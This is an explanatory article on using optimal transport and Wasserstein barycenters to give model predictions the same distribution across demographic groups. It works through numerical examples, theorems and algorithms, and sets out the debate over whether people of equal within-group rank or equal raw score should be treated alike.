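# Optimal transport for group fairness in predictions, and its effects on how similar individuals are treated

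## Predictions, groups and three ways of calling people similar

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Researchers on fairness in machine learning use it to adjust a model's predictions so that they have the same distribution in every demographic group, such as men and women, while changing them as little as possible. The adjustment depends on a person's rank within their own group, so two people in different groups who started with the same prediction can end up with different ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is the purpose of the method or a defect in it.

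The models considered here output a number. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) uses motor insurance, where the "pure premium" is the yearly loss an insurer expects from a driver with given characteristics. If every claim costs the same, the premium is proportional to the chance of a claim, which averaged 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women in the paper's data. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses salaries. Its model predicts what the market currently pays someone with a given CV, so if the market underpays a minority, an accurate model will reproduce the underpayment.

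The sensitive attribute, or group label, is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared. It is sex in the insurance data and majority or minority status in the salary example. A raw score is the model's prediction for a person before any fairness adjustment, and an adjusted score is the prediction after it.

### Why deleting the label leaves the gap

Deleting the group label from the data, the obvious remedy, can leave the same information in the remaining features. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out this weakness in *Counterfactual Fairness*, which lists the approach among the standard definitions of fairness as "fairness through unawareness". Sharma (2026), writing from inside the lending industry in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of such features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds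 the name on a CV and a person's browsing history, in which many small signals combine.

Such a feature doesn't have to track group membership closely overall. Sharma's example is a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for some of its members. For most people, it gives little information about group membership, but a flexible model can split on the "yes" and treat exactly those members differently.

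A gap can also remain when no feature is acting as a stand-in. If the groups differ on a feature that bears on the outcome, a rule computed from that feature alone will usually give them different distributions of predictions. In practice the two causes are hard to separate. Charpentier and colleagues recall the American "residential security maps" of the 1930s, which outlined in red the districts that officials considered riskiest for mortgages. Those districts had many dilapidated houses and, as sociologists noticed in the 1970s, a high proportion of Black residents. A district code gives a model information about both, and deleting race from the data does not separate them.

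A prediction rule is group-aware if it takes the group label as an input when making a prediction, and group-blind otherwise. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) calls these the aware and unaware settings and defines parity in both. A group-blind rule may still be designed using training data that includes the label. According to *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), group-blind predictions that meet a parity requirement also implicitly rely on estimates of the label.

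### Ranks, quantiles and parity in a list of ten scores

Ten invented raw scores are enough to define the remaining statistical terms. They are predicted salaries, in thousands, for five women and five men.

| Rank in own group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 54 | 60 |

A group's distribution function, $F$, gives the share of the group scoring $t$ or less, for any number $t$. Four of the five women score 44 or less, so $F_{\text{women}}(44) = 0.8$. For the men, $F_{\text{men}}(44) = 0.6$. A person's rank is their own group's distribution function at their score. The quantile function, $Q$, converts a share to a score. $Q(u)$ is the lowest score at which the distribution function reaches $u$, so $Q_{\text{men}}(0.8) = 48$. Applying the women's $F$ and then the men's $Q$ converts a woman's score of 44 to a rank of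 0.8, and that rank to a score of 48. The transport formula is built from such steps.

A person's rank depends on the other people in their group as well as on their own score. If the woman who scored 54 had not applied, the woman who scored 44 would rank 1.0 instead of 0.8, even though nothing about her had changed.

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Chzhen and colleagues write it as a condition on the largest difference between the groups' distribution functions. For a prediction $g$ and any two groups $s$ and $s'$,

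$$\sup_t \left| P(g \le t \mid s) - P(g \le t \mid s') \right| = 0 .$$

Many decisions use the prediction only through a cut-off, such as interviewing everyone who scores above 50. A common, weaker requirement for these decisions is that the share of people above that one cut-off be equal across groups. The ten scores meet this requirement at 50, since one woman in five and one man in five score higher, but fail it at 42, where two women and three men do. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for imposing parity on the whole distribution, which guarantees equal shares wherever the cut-off is later set. The paper calls this strong demographic parity.

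Equal averages are also a weaker condition than equal distributions. For the motor data, Charpentier and colleagues first consider raising women's predictions by about 6% and lowering men's by 3%, which brings both averages to the overall 8.67%. They set this aside as too simple because it ignores the other differences between the distributions. In the ten-score example, the women average 38.8 and the men 45.2. Adding 6.4 to every woman's score closes that gap, but two women and only one man then score above 50, so parity no longer holds at that cut-off.

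Even full demographic parity constrains only the two groups' lists of scores, not who receives which score. If the women are given the men's five scores in reverse order, the woman who had 54 gets 34 and the woman who had 28 gets 60. Parity now holds exactly, but the result is clearly unfair to the woman who had 54. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) made the general point early that a rule can satisfy parity between groups and still treat individuals in blatantly unfair ways. A further criterion is needed to specify which people should be treated similarly.

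### Equal rank, equal score

One answer is that people are similar when they have the same rank within their own groups. Chzhen and colleagues apply this to salaries, so that two candidates from different groups should get the same adjusted salary if their market salaries rank equally high within their groups. By this definition, the woman on 44 in the list is similar to the man on 48. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, call this "relative similarity" and contrast it with the more familiar idea that people with similar qualifications should get similar outcomes.

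The familiar idea has a formal version, individual fairness, which comes from Dwork and colleagues. They assume a measure of distance $d(i,j)$ between any two people, small when the two are similar for the task at hand. A rule $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if

$$D\big(M(i), M(j)\big) \le d(i,j)$$

for every pair, where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outputs may differ no faster than inputs do. For a rule $g$ that returns a single number, the same idea reads $|g(i) - g(j)| \le K\,d(i,j)$, with a constant $K$ that sets how strict the requirement is. A rule that predicts the same number for everyone always passes, so the condition has to work alongside some demand for accuracy.

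What individual fairness requires then depends on how the distance between people is defined. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to define it publicly and leave it open to revision, and conceded that it would usually be only "society's current best approximation to the truth". They also allowed the distance to take account of groups, as when admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If distance were measured by rank within the group, equal rank would be a special case of individual fairness, so the dispute is over what the distance should measure.

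Xu and Strohmer settle that for the adjustment step by measuring distance in raw scores. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two people's raw scores and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their groups, the adjusted scores must satisfy

$$|g(y_1, s_1) - g(y_2, s_2)| \le K\,|y_1 - y_2|$$

whatever the groups are. (They state it with a strict inequality.) When the two raw scores are equal the right-hand side is zero, and the adjusted scores must be equal as well. The condition therefore rules out any same-score gap, meaning a difference between the adjusted scores of two people from different groups who had the same raw score. On this reading the woman on 44 has her equal in the man on 44. Xu and Strohmer also consider a looser version, under which people whose raw scores lie within $\epsilon$ of each other must end up within $\delta$ of each other. That leaves room for a same-score gap smaller than $\delta$. How far either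 version can coexist with demographic parity is the subject of their theorems.

### Oneself in the other group

The remaining approach is to ask whether a woman would have received the same prediction had she been a man, without comparing her with anyone else. This question has two readings, which are easy to confuse because both are called "counterfactual consistency".

A prediction rule has label-flip consistency if changing "woman" to "man" on an application form, with every other entry left as it was, doesn't change the prediction. It has counterfactual fairness if the prediction stays the same when the whole form is changed to what it would have said had the applicant been a man. Many entries might then differ. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) give the example of height, where the counterpart of a woman of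 5'4" is a man of perhaps 5'10" rather than a man of 5'4".

Kusner and colleagues gave counterfactual fairness its definition. Write $A$ for the group label, $X$ for the other recorded features and $U$ for background traits that the label does not cause. The prediction $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with $X = x$ and $A = a$, every possible prediction $y$ and every other label $a'$,

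$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big).$$

The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means "in a world where the label had been $a'$". Checking the equation takes three steps: inferring the person's background traits from the recorded data, changing the label and recomputing every feature it influences, and predicting again. These steps require a causal model of which features the label influences and how.

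The definition compares probabilities because a person's features may not determine everything about their counterfactual life. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a student whose homework reflects ability, gender and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. In their version, the counterfactual student has the same ability, but the chance events are redrawn at random.

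A car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows how much the two readings can differ. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a simple numerical version, aggressiveness is $U$, accident risk equals $U$, and fondness for red cars is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. A member with aggressiveness 2 then has a fondness of 3.

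Suppose first that the insurer fits a group-blind linear regression on car colour alone. If half of all drivers belong to the group and $U$ has variance 1, each unit of fondness adds 0.8 to the predicted risk. Changing the group label on this driver's file does not change the prediction, so the rule has label-flip consistency. But if the driver had belonged to the other group, the fondness would have been 2 and the predicted risk 0.8 lower, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness.

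If the regression also uses the label, it gives $X - A$, which recovers aggressiveness exactly. The prediction is 2 for both this driver and the driver's counterfactual self, so the rule is counterfactually fair. It fails the label flip, however, because changing the label to 0 while keeping fondness at 3 raises the prediction from 2 to 3. In this example, including the label removes the counterfactual unfairness caused by deleting it. This result depends on the assumed causal model, and Kusner and colleagues show that it changes if, for example, the group label also affects the outcome directly.

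The label flip is a weak test because any group-blind rule passes it automatically. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) illustrates this with a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience. Both features are correlated with gender in the data, but there is no gender entry to flip. Rank-based adjustment, by contrast, can fail the test. If the woman who scored 44 is relabelled as a man and keeps her raw score, her rank drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so her adjusted score will generally fall. A critic who objects to this relies on label-flip consistency, while a defender who replies that she would have had a higher raw score as a man relies on the fuller counterfactual.

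In the red-car example, a group member's counterfactual self also differs from a driver outside the group who has the same features. The member has a fondness of 3 and aggressiveness 2, while an outsider with the same fondness must have aggressiveness 3. Treating people with equal features alike would mean charging both the same premium, but the counterfactually fair rule charges the outsider more.

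Two people can be similar in one of these three senses but not in another. The woman and the man on 44 have the same raw score, but she ranks higher within her group, at 0.8 to his 0.6. The list doesn't show what she would have scored as a man, but if being a woman lowered her score by 10, she would have scored 54, above both the man on 44 and the man on 48.

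## How optimal transport aligns predictions across groups

Demographic parity doesn't specify which distribution the groups should share or who should get which score in it. Optimal transport determines both by changing the raw scores as little as possible. The resulting formula produces the same-score gap that critics object to, in which people from different groups with the same raw score can receive different adjusted scores.

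### What counts as a small change

The method measures change by its average square, so moving one person by 10 points counts as much as moving 25 people by 2. The reason for squaring is that it ties the size of the change to accuracy. Write $Z$ for the outcome that the model tries to predict, $x$ for a person's features and $s$ for their group. Let $f(x,s)$ be the average outcome among people with those features and that label, which is the best prediction anyone can make from $x$ and $s$ if errors count by their squares. For any other prediction $g$,

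$$E[(Z-g)^2] = E[(Z-f)^2] + E[(f-g)^2].$$

The cross term is zero because $Z-f$ averages to zero among people with the same features and label, and $f-g$ is the same for all of them. Only the last term depends on $g$, so the most accurate prediction that satisfies parity is the one closest to $f$.

In practice, $f$ is unknown, so the adjustment starts from a trained model's estimate of it, the raw score, which may even ignore the group label. The adjustment produces the score nearest to the raw score among all scores that satisfy parity. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) calls this the estimator's "projection to fairness". It is also the most accurate of these scores only if the raw score was the best prediction.

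### Why the cheapest map keeps people in order

Suppose the target distribution is already fixed. There are many ways to assign its scores to the members of a group, and each has its own average squared change. The smallest is the squared Wasserstein distance between the group's distribution $\mu$ and the target $\nu$,

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \min E[(A-B)^2],$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a score $A$ from $\mu$ with a score $B$ from $\nu$.

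For scores on a line, a comparison of two people is enough to find it. Let their raw scores be $a < b$ and the two available targets $c < d$. Giving the higher target to the lower scorer, instead of keeping the two in order, raises the total cost by

$$(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2 - (a-c)^2 - (b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c),$$

which is positive. In the ten-score list, moving the women on 44 and 54 to the men's 48 and 60 costs 16 + 36 = 52 in order and 256 + 36 = 292 crossed. Uncrossing any crossed pair lowers the cost, so the cheapest assignment has no crossed pairs, and everyone keeps their rank. The map is therefore $T(y) = Q_\nu(F_\mu(y))$: convert the raw score to a rank, then look up the target's score at that rank. The distance follows directly,

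$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_\mu(u) - Q_\nu(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

The women and men in the list differ by 6, 8, 8, 4 and 6 at the five ranks, which gives a squared distance of 43.2.

Optimal transport keeps people in order within their group because doing so moves scores along a line by the smallest total amount. The reasoning so far does not depend on the idea that people of equal rank deserve equal treatment, and whether that is a good principle of fairness is a separate question.

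### The barycenter as an average at each rank

Moving the women onto the men's distribution would achieve parity, but the women would then bear the whole change. The Wasserstein barycenter is the target that minimises the total. If group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the population, the quantity to minimise over the target's quantile function $q$ is

$$\int_0^1 \sum_s p_s \big(Q_s(u) - q(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

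This splits into a separate problem at each rank: find the one number closest, in weighted squares, to the groups' scores at that rank. That number is their weighted mean, so the barycenter has the quantile function $\sum_s p_s Q_s(u)$. (An average of increasing functions is increasing, so this is always a valid quantile function.)

For the ten-score list, the barycenter is 31, 36, 40, 46 and 57. The woman who scored 44 and the man who scored 48 both get 46, while the man who scored 44 gets 40, so two people with the same original score end up 6 points apart. The mean squared change is 10.8, half what it would be if only the women's scores changed.

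Averaging scores at each rank gives a different distribution from pooling them. If two groups of equal size have scores clustered around 40 and 60, the pooled distribution has a hump at each value, while the barycenter has a single hump at 50.

### The theorem

Chzhen and colleagues proved in 2020 that no prediction satisfying parity is more accurate than the one built this way. Le Gouic and colleagues had posted the same result shortly before, and the two teams worked independently. The theorem assumes that the raw scores have a density in every group, which rules out ties. The best prediction under parity is then

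$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

The formula takes the person's rank, finds the raw score at that rank in every group, and averages these scores by group size.

The proof gives a lower bound on the mean squared change in scores and shows that the formula attains it. Any prediction that satisfies parity has the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $s$, matching each person's raw score with their new score gives one of the pairings in the definition of the Wasserstein distance, so the mean squared change in that group is at least $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$. The barycenter is the choice of $\nu$ that minimizes the average of these bounds over groups, so no prediction that satisfies parity can have a smaller average change than this minimum. The formula attains the minimum because it moves each group to the barycenter by the map that gives the smallest mean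 squared change.

The theorem also shows how much parity increases prediction error. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) expresses the smallest possible error under parity as the ordinary prediction error plus the groups' average squared distance to the barycenter. For two groups, the added error is $p_1 p_2 W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$, so it grows with the square of the distance between their distributions. Le Gouic and colleagues extend the result to any requirement that depends only on the groups' distributions of predictions, such as a fixed ratio between acceptance rates. The added error is again the transport distance to the nearest distributions that meet the requirement.

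Because the weights are group sizes, members of a small group move further. If a minority makes up 20% of candidates, a minority candidate moves four-fifths of the way to the salary of their equal-ranked counterpart in the majority, and the counterpart moves one-fifth of the way back. Chzhen and colleagues point out that if the majority candidate's salary was higher, an employer who hires both then pays more in total, by 0.6 of the gap between the two salaries. Over the whole population, the changes cancel because there are four majority candidates for every minority one, so the overall average score stays the same.

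### Two groups worked through

Suppose a group-blind model scores applicants from two groups of equal size. Group A's raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and group B's have mean 50 and standard deviation 5. At any rank, the scores in both groups lie the same number of standard deviations from their group's mean, so the barycenter is normal too, with mean 55 and standard deviation 7.5. The transport maps are straight lines. A raw score $y$ becomes

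$$10 + 0.75y \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad -20 + 1.5y \ \text{ in group B}.$$

| Raw score | Adjusted score in A | Adjusted score in B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32.5 | 25 | −7.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 55 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 55 | 70 | 15 |

In the bottom row, a member of B with a raw score of 60 is two standard deviations above B's mean. The score at the same position in A is 80, so the adjusted score is the average of 60 and 80, which is 70. A member of A with a raw score of 60 is at A's mean. B's mean is 50, so this person's adjusted score is 55. The adjustment therefore creates a 15-point gap between two people who had the same raw score.

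In the top row, a raw score of 30 drops to 25 for a member of B but rises to 32.5 for a member of A, even though B is the lower-scoring group. B's scores are bunched together, so a 30 is far more unusual there than in A. Its counterpart in A is a 20, and the average of the two is 25. Members of B lose and members of A gain only below 40, which is two standard deviations below the mean in both groups. About 2.3% of each group score that low. If the two groups had the same spread, everyone in B would gain 5 points and everyone in A would lose 5.

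The mean squared change is 31.25 in each group. Moving the means by 5 points contributes 25, and changing the standard deviations by 2.5 contributes 6.25. If the raw scores were the best predictions available from the features and group label, these changes would raise the model's mean squared error by exactly 31.25.

An adjusted score also depends on people in the other group. Suppose A's mean rises to 70, perhaps because stronger candidates from A apply, while everyone in B keeps the same raw score. The barycenter's mean becomes 60. The member of B with a raw score of 60 now has a counterpart in A who scores 90 instead of 80, so this member's adjusted score rises from 70 to 75.

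Suppose the organisation accepts everyone who scores above 60. It accepts 50% of A and 2.3% of B using raw scores, but 25.2% of each group using adjusted scores. This is equivalent to a raw-score cut-off of 66.7 for A and 53.3 for B. Roughly a quarter of A's members, with raw scores between 60 and 66.7, lose their place, while 23% of B's members, with raw scores between 53.3 and 60, gain one. The adjustment preserves the average score but not the number of people above a given cut-off, and here the total accepted falls slightly, from 26.1% to 25.2% of all applicants.

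The model in this example does not take the group label as input, but the adjustment needs it to rank each person within their group. Rules that don't use the label need a different construction.

### From the formula to an algorithm

The formula needs the full distribution of raw scores in each group. Estimating these distributions doesn't require outcomes, so Chzhen and colleagues use unlabelled data, which records each person's features and group but not their outcome. Their algorithm takes any trained model and works as follows.

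1. Split each group's unlabelled sample into two halves. One half will supply ranks and the other will supply scores.
2. Compute the model's raw score for everyone in the sample, add a tiny random number to each, and sort each half.
3. For a new person, compute the raw score, add a tiny random number, and find its position in the rank half of the person's own group.
4. Read off the score at the corresponding position in the other half of every group's sample, and average these scores by group size.

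The sorting happens once. After that, each new person needs only a search in a sorted list.

The random numbers, known as jitter, break ties. Some models, such as decision trees, give many people the same score, and a rule without randomness can only move these people together. It may then be impossible to match the groups' distributions. Le Gouic and colleagues' version of the theorem for distributions with ties is randomised for this reason. With jitter, if 30% of a group share one score, their ranks spread at random over 30 percentage points. Two people in the same group with identical features can then receive quite different adjusted scores, even if the jitter is as small as 0.00001.

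In return, the parity guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution. Let $N$ be the size of the smaller group's unlabelled sample. For any two groups, the largest difference between their distribution functions is, in expectation, at most

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}} .$$

This comes to 6 percentage points for a sample of 10,000 and 19 points for 1,000. If the probabilities are first averaged over all the samples that might have been drawn, a much tighter bound of $2/(N+2)$ holds, and the difference vanishes when the groups' samples are equally large. These averaged results don't guarantee a small difference for the particular sample someone has to use.

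Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm on five datasets. The table gives their results with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The parity gap is the largest difference between the groups' distribution functions on test data.

| Prediction | Parity gap, raw | Parity gap, adjusted | Squared error, raw | Squared error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities, by racial make-up | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
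| Law students' grades, by race | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Grades in a US youth survey, by race | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades, by gender | 0.45 | 0.02 | 3.59 | 4.18 |
| First-semester university grades, by gender | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

The measured parity gaps are well below the bound. In the crime data, which cover about 1,000 communities in each group, the bound is at least 0.19 and the measured gap is 0.08. For random forests, the algorithm's gap was on average about 53% smaller than that of the strongest competing method, but its error was about 12% higher.

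The rise in error on the crime data is close to what the theorem predicts. The two sets of communities are almost equal in number and have average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. The difference in averages alone implies a rise of about a quarter of $0.22^2$, or 0.012, and the observed rise is 0.013. The 39% rise in error on the law student data is harder to explain, because the raw predictions were already near parity. Part of it may come from how the researchers tuned the models, since they chose the setting with the smallest parity gap from a shortlist of accurate ones.

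This algorithm ranks each person within a reference sample, so a different sample would give the same person a somewhat different rank and adjusted score. In the two-group example, suppose the reference sample contains 200 members of B, half of them used for ranks. The estimated rank of a member at B's average is then typically off by 0.05, which shifts the adjusted score by about 0.9 points. The choice of sample matters as well as its size. An employer who ranks this year's applicants against last year's will give them different scores from one who ranks them against each other.

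### How far the optimality extends

The theorem describes the best prediction when the distributions are known, but it doesn't show that training an ordinary model and then adjusting it is the best way to learn from limited data. An algorithm that included parity in training from the start might do better. Earlier proofs of optimality under parity assumed particular kinds of data, such as linear models with normally distributed features.

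*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) gives a general result about worst-case error, the largest expected error over a class of possible data distributions. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error. The paper shows that learning under parity is at least as hard as ordinary regression, and harder by at most a constant factor plus the error in estimating the transport maps. When the estimation error is the smaller part, adjusting a minimax-optimal ordinary model achieves the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate, so anyone who accepts parity can concentrate on building a good ordinary model.

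The result assumes that the transport maps do not stretch or squeeze differences between scores by more than a fixed factor (the slopes of 0.75 and 1.5 in the worked example would be acceptable) and that the learner has no advance knowledge of how the groups differ. Fukuchi also measures error as distance from the best prediction that satisfies parity, which excludes the accuracy lost by imposing parity.

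The other restriction in the theorem is squared error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, remove it for a broad range of losses. Let $C(y,q)$ be the expected loss from predicting $q$ for someone whose raw score is $y$. Their main condition is that a higher raw score must always make it more worthwhile to raise the prediction (formally, $\partial^2 C/\partial y\,\partial q < 0$). The best prediction under parity is then still a single function of a person's rank in their own group. At rank $u$ its value is the $q$ that minimises

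$$\sum_s p_s\, C\big(Q_s(u), q\big).$$

This again gives the weighted average for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, so the same formula applies to the probability of an insurance claim or a loan default. For absolute error, the result is the median of a mixture of distributions, which generally has no closed-form expression. Feng and colleagues handle such cases by converting raw scores to ranks and then fitting the common function of rank to observed outcomes, which requires labelled data.

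Rank matching therefore doesn't depend on the choice of squared error. Under any of these losses, two people of equal rank within their groups receive the same adjusted score, and the loss only determines what that score is. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) show in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that adjusted scores still depend on rank when the groups' distributions need only be close rather than equal.

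### Features, training or scores

Transport can be applied at stages other than the final score, and the earliest of these methods changed the features. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, started from a US legal doctrine under which a selection process that looks neutral can still be unlawful if its results differ widely between groups. They wanted to remove enough group information from a dataset that any model trained on it, including a secret one, would pass this legal test.

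Feldman and colleagues repair one numerical feature at a time, replacing each person's value with the value at the same within-group rank in a "median" distribution. This distribution minimises the total absolute distance to the groups' distributions, instead of the squared distance. In their invented example, women's SAT scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. The repaired scores have mean 475 and standard deviation 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both receive 625. Feldman and colleagues compare this repair to the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, where the schools correspond to the groups.

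Repairing each feature separately can leave group information in combinations of features. Suppose mathematics and verbal scores are positively correlated in one group and negatively correlated in the other. After repair, each score has the same distribution in both groups, but the sum of the two scores still varies far more in the first group, so a model that uses the sum will violate parity.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, therefore move all the features at once, taking each group's joint distribution to a common barycenter. If the repaired features have the same joint distribution in both groups, so does anything computed from them, and every model trained on them satisfies parity. The difficulty is computational. People described by several features have no single order, so the rank formula no longer applies and software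 has to approximate the map. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compared several ways of doing this by training a simple classifier on the repaired data. Most of them improved fairness. Methods that work directly with the sample points tended to lose accuracy, and methods based on neural networks tended to keep it but leave part of the gap.

A developer can also build transport into training. In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) add a transport-based penalty to the training loss, for both classification and regression. They also explain why the right transport cost depends on how the score is used. For predicted numbers, squared cost leads to the barycenter described above. For yes/no decisions made with a cut-off, absolute cost leads to a different barycenter, which changes the fewest decisions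 on average.

The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes two further variants. One reweights the training examples to achieve parity while keeping the data close to the original in Wasserstein distance. The other applies the barycenter to model outputs when there are several groups and more than two classes.

None of these methods can achieve lower squared error than adjusting the best raw score. The theorem covers every prediction that satisfies parity, including those of a model trained on fully repaired features. Feature repair usually does worse because it also removes group differences that the prediction would not have used. Its advantage is that the same repaired data can be used for many models, including ones not yet planned.

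### EquiPy and more than one attribute

*EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) provides the score adjustment as an open-source Python package. The user supplies predictions and group labels for a calibration set, preferably of people the model was not trained on, and the package estimates the ranks and quantiles from these. It does not require outcomes or access to the model. It adds jitter of 0.0001 by default, and a setting allows partial adjustment. In a demonstration on US census data, where the model predicts the logarithm of income, adjusting for one ethnic group raises the mean squared error only from 0.544 to 0.552.

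Correcting for sex and ethnicity together by treating every combination as its own group multiplies the number of groups, and some will have too few members for reliable ranks. EquiPy instead corrects for one attribute and then applies the next correction to the result. Fernandes Machado and colleagues state that the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final scores.

Each correction uses only one attribute, so gaps can remain between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose there are four equally large groups whose scores have the same spread. White women and Black men average 60, and Black women and white men average 50. Women as a whole then have the same distribution as men, and Black people have the same distribution as white people. Neither correction changes any scores, so Black women remain 10 points behind white women.

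## The case for treating equal ranks alike

Optimal transport matches people by their rank within their group because this achieves demographic parity while changing the scores as little as possible. Its defenders also make a moral argument that if something has distorted a whole group's scores, a person's rank within the group is a better guide to their merit or risk than their raw score.

Suppose everyone has a true merit $m$, and the raw score of a person in group $s$ is $h_s(m)$. The function $h_s$ can shift, stretch or squeeze the whole group's scores, and it can differ between groups, but it is increasing, so it keeps people in the right order. Suppose also that merit has the same distribution function $G$ in every group. A person's rank is then

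$$F_s\big(h_s(m)\big) = G(m),$$

which depends on their merit and not on their group. Two people of equal rank have equal merit. Two people from different groups with the same raw score usually don't, because the distortion held one of them back more than the other. On these premises, the same-score gap corrects an error in the raw scores.

It is impossible to refute the premises from the raw scores alone, because a pair of increasing functions, one for each group, could have produced any two smooth score distributions from a common distribution of merit. Supporting the argument therefore requires outside evidence that a distortion exists.

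Defenders also point out that transport keeps the order within each group and changes scores as little in total as parity allows. These are reasons to prefer transport to other ways of reaching parity, so they are irrelevant to someone who rejects parity. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, proved a related result about pairs of people in the same group. They measure how much an adjustment changes the difference between two people's scores, square it, and average over all such pairs. Among rules that satisfy parity, transport to the barycenter minimizes this average. The average is zero if the groups' distributions differ only in their means, since everyone's score in a group then moves by the same amount. The result does not cover pairs from different groups.

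### When equal rank means equal CV

The argument is most convincing when the groups have the same qualifications but the market rewards them differently. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same distribution of CVs, and the market pays women 10% less than men with the same CV. If an accurate group-aware model predicts a salary of 50,000 for a man, it will predict 45,000 for a woman with the same CV. Because the two groups have the same distribution of CVs, the share of women at or below 45,000 equals the share of men at or below 50,000. The man and the woman therefore have the same rank within their groups, and transport gives both of them 47,500.

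In this case, transport restores label-flip consistency. Before the adjustment, changing "woman" to "man" on the form raised the prediction by 5,000. After the adjustment, the change has no effect on the prediction, because the raw score it produces has the same rank among men as the original raw score had among women.

A simpler method also gives 47,500. *CAFP* (2026) describes averaging a model's predictions for a person over both values of the group label. The averaged prediction depends only on the CV, so it satisfies parity whenever CVs have the same distribution in both groups. *CAFP* states this result for two groups of equal size. For groups of unequal size, weighting the average by group size still gives the same answer as transport in the salary example.

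Even here, rank determines only who should receive the same salary, not how much it should be. If the market pays men correctly and underpays women, both should receive 50,000. Transport instead lowers the man's salary by 2,500. Both would get 49,000 if women were 20% of the workforce, and 46,000 if they were 80%.

The example also depends on the market penalising every woman without changing how women rank against each other. Suppose it penalises only women who have taken a career break, by 30%. A woman who took a break and whose CV would earn a man 60,000 then gets 42,000, and ranks below a woman without a break whose CV would earn a man 50,000. Transport preserves this mistaken order.

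### When the gap comes from the features

Suppose a group-blind model predicts a salary of 30,000 plus 1,000 for each year of experience. Men average 15 years and women 10, with the same spread, and the groups are equal in size. A man and a woman who both have 12 years of experience get the same raw score of 42,000, so the model already has label-flip consistency. Transport adds 2,500 to every woman's score and subtracts 2,500 from every man's. The woman now gets 44,500 and the man 39,500, so flipping the label changes the prediction by 5,000. Averaging over the label would have left both at 42,000.

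*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) measures how equally people with the same non-sensitive features are treated by dividing the lowest premium among them by the highest, so 1 means equal treatment. For these salaries, transport raises the ratio from 0.9 to 1 when the market underpays women at every CV, but lowers it from 1 to 0.89 when the gap comes from experience.

A defender can still favour transport in the second case but must argue that recorded experience is itself a distorted measure, perhaps because CVs omit unpaid work that builds the same skills. Fernandes Machado and colleagues accept that parity requires correcting for group differences of this kind. They give the example of height, which differs between the sexes, so a score that satisfies parity must correct for that difference even if the model never uses sex. Whether the correction is sensible depends on the use. It may be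 right for a salary, but it would be wrong for a drug dose that doctors set by body size.

### Two assumptions about group gaps

Friedler and colleagues named the opposing assumptions in 2016. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines them precisely. Under "we're all equal", every group has the same distribution of the true characteristic that matters for the decision. Under "what you see is what you get", the recorded data reflect that characteristic accurately. If the groups' recorded distributions differ, the assumptions cannot both be true, but both can be false, for example when a real gap exists and the data exaggerate it.

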